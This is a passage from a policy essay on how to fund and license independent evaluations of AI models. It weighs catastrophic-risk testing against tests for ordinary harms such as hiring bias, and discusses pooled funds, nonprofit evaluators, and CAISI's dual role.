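The Illinois law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues think this is a mistake, because people more often suffer from ordinary failures, such as bias in a hiring tool. They also object that developers would set the agenda. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

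Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate how people use AI in practice, so they might benefit from a broader law. But they are right that a safe model can still become part of a harmful product. The same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside check.

Public money and compulsory fees are most useful for tests that nobody else will pay for, and buyers have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect other people. It is therefore reasonable to start by concentrating on catastrophic risk. Tests for discrimination deserve similar funding, because the people a hiring tool rejects aren't its buyers either. A law could fund these tests by charging the companies that sell or use such tools, without taking money away from tests of frontier models.

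### What would remain for nonprofits and governments

None of these schemes limits paid evaluation to for-profit firms. A nonprofit could carry out the Illinois audits or become an IVO. METR's policy would stop it from taking a developer's fee, but a pooled fund would remove much of the reason for that policy, and Barnes has said that METR could press developers to contribute more to one. A pooled fund would therefore help nonprofits more than an audit law that let each developer choose its own auditor.

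Donors would still have to pay for tests that no law requires. They could also fund research into risks that lawmakers haven't recognised, and pay outsiders to check whether licensed evaluators do good work. The grants for new methods that Kalkar and colleagues propose would cover part of this, but a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators is a poor source of money for criticism of their work.

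Governments would write the rules, license evaluators, enforce payment and keep responsibility for tests that need classified information. Even the Trump administration, which prefers self-regulation, has kept a role in testing. In June 2026 it created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

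Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that licenses evaluators should not also conduct evaluations. CAISI already tests models, and the Great American AI Act would put it in charge of licensing evaluators. It might then have to decide whether to renew the licence of an evaluator that had publicly contradicted CAISI's findings. Congress could avoid this by giving the licensing to another body and leaving CAISI to test models and develop methods.
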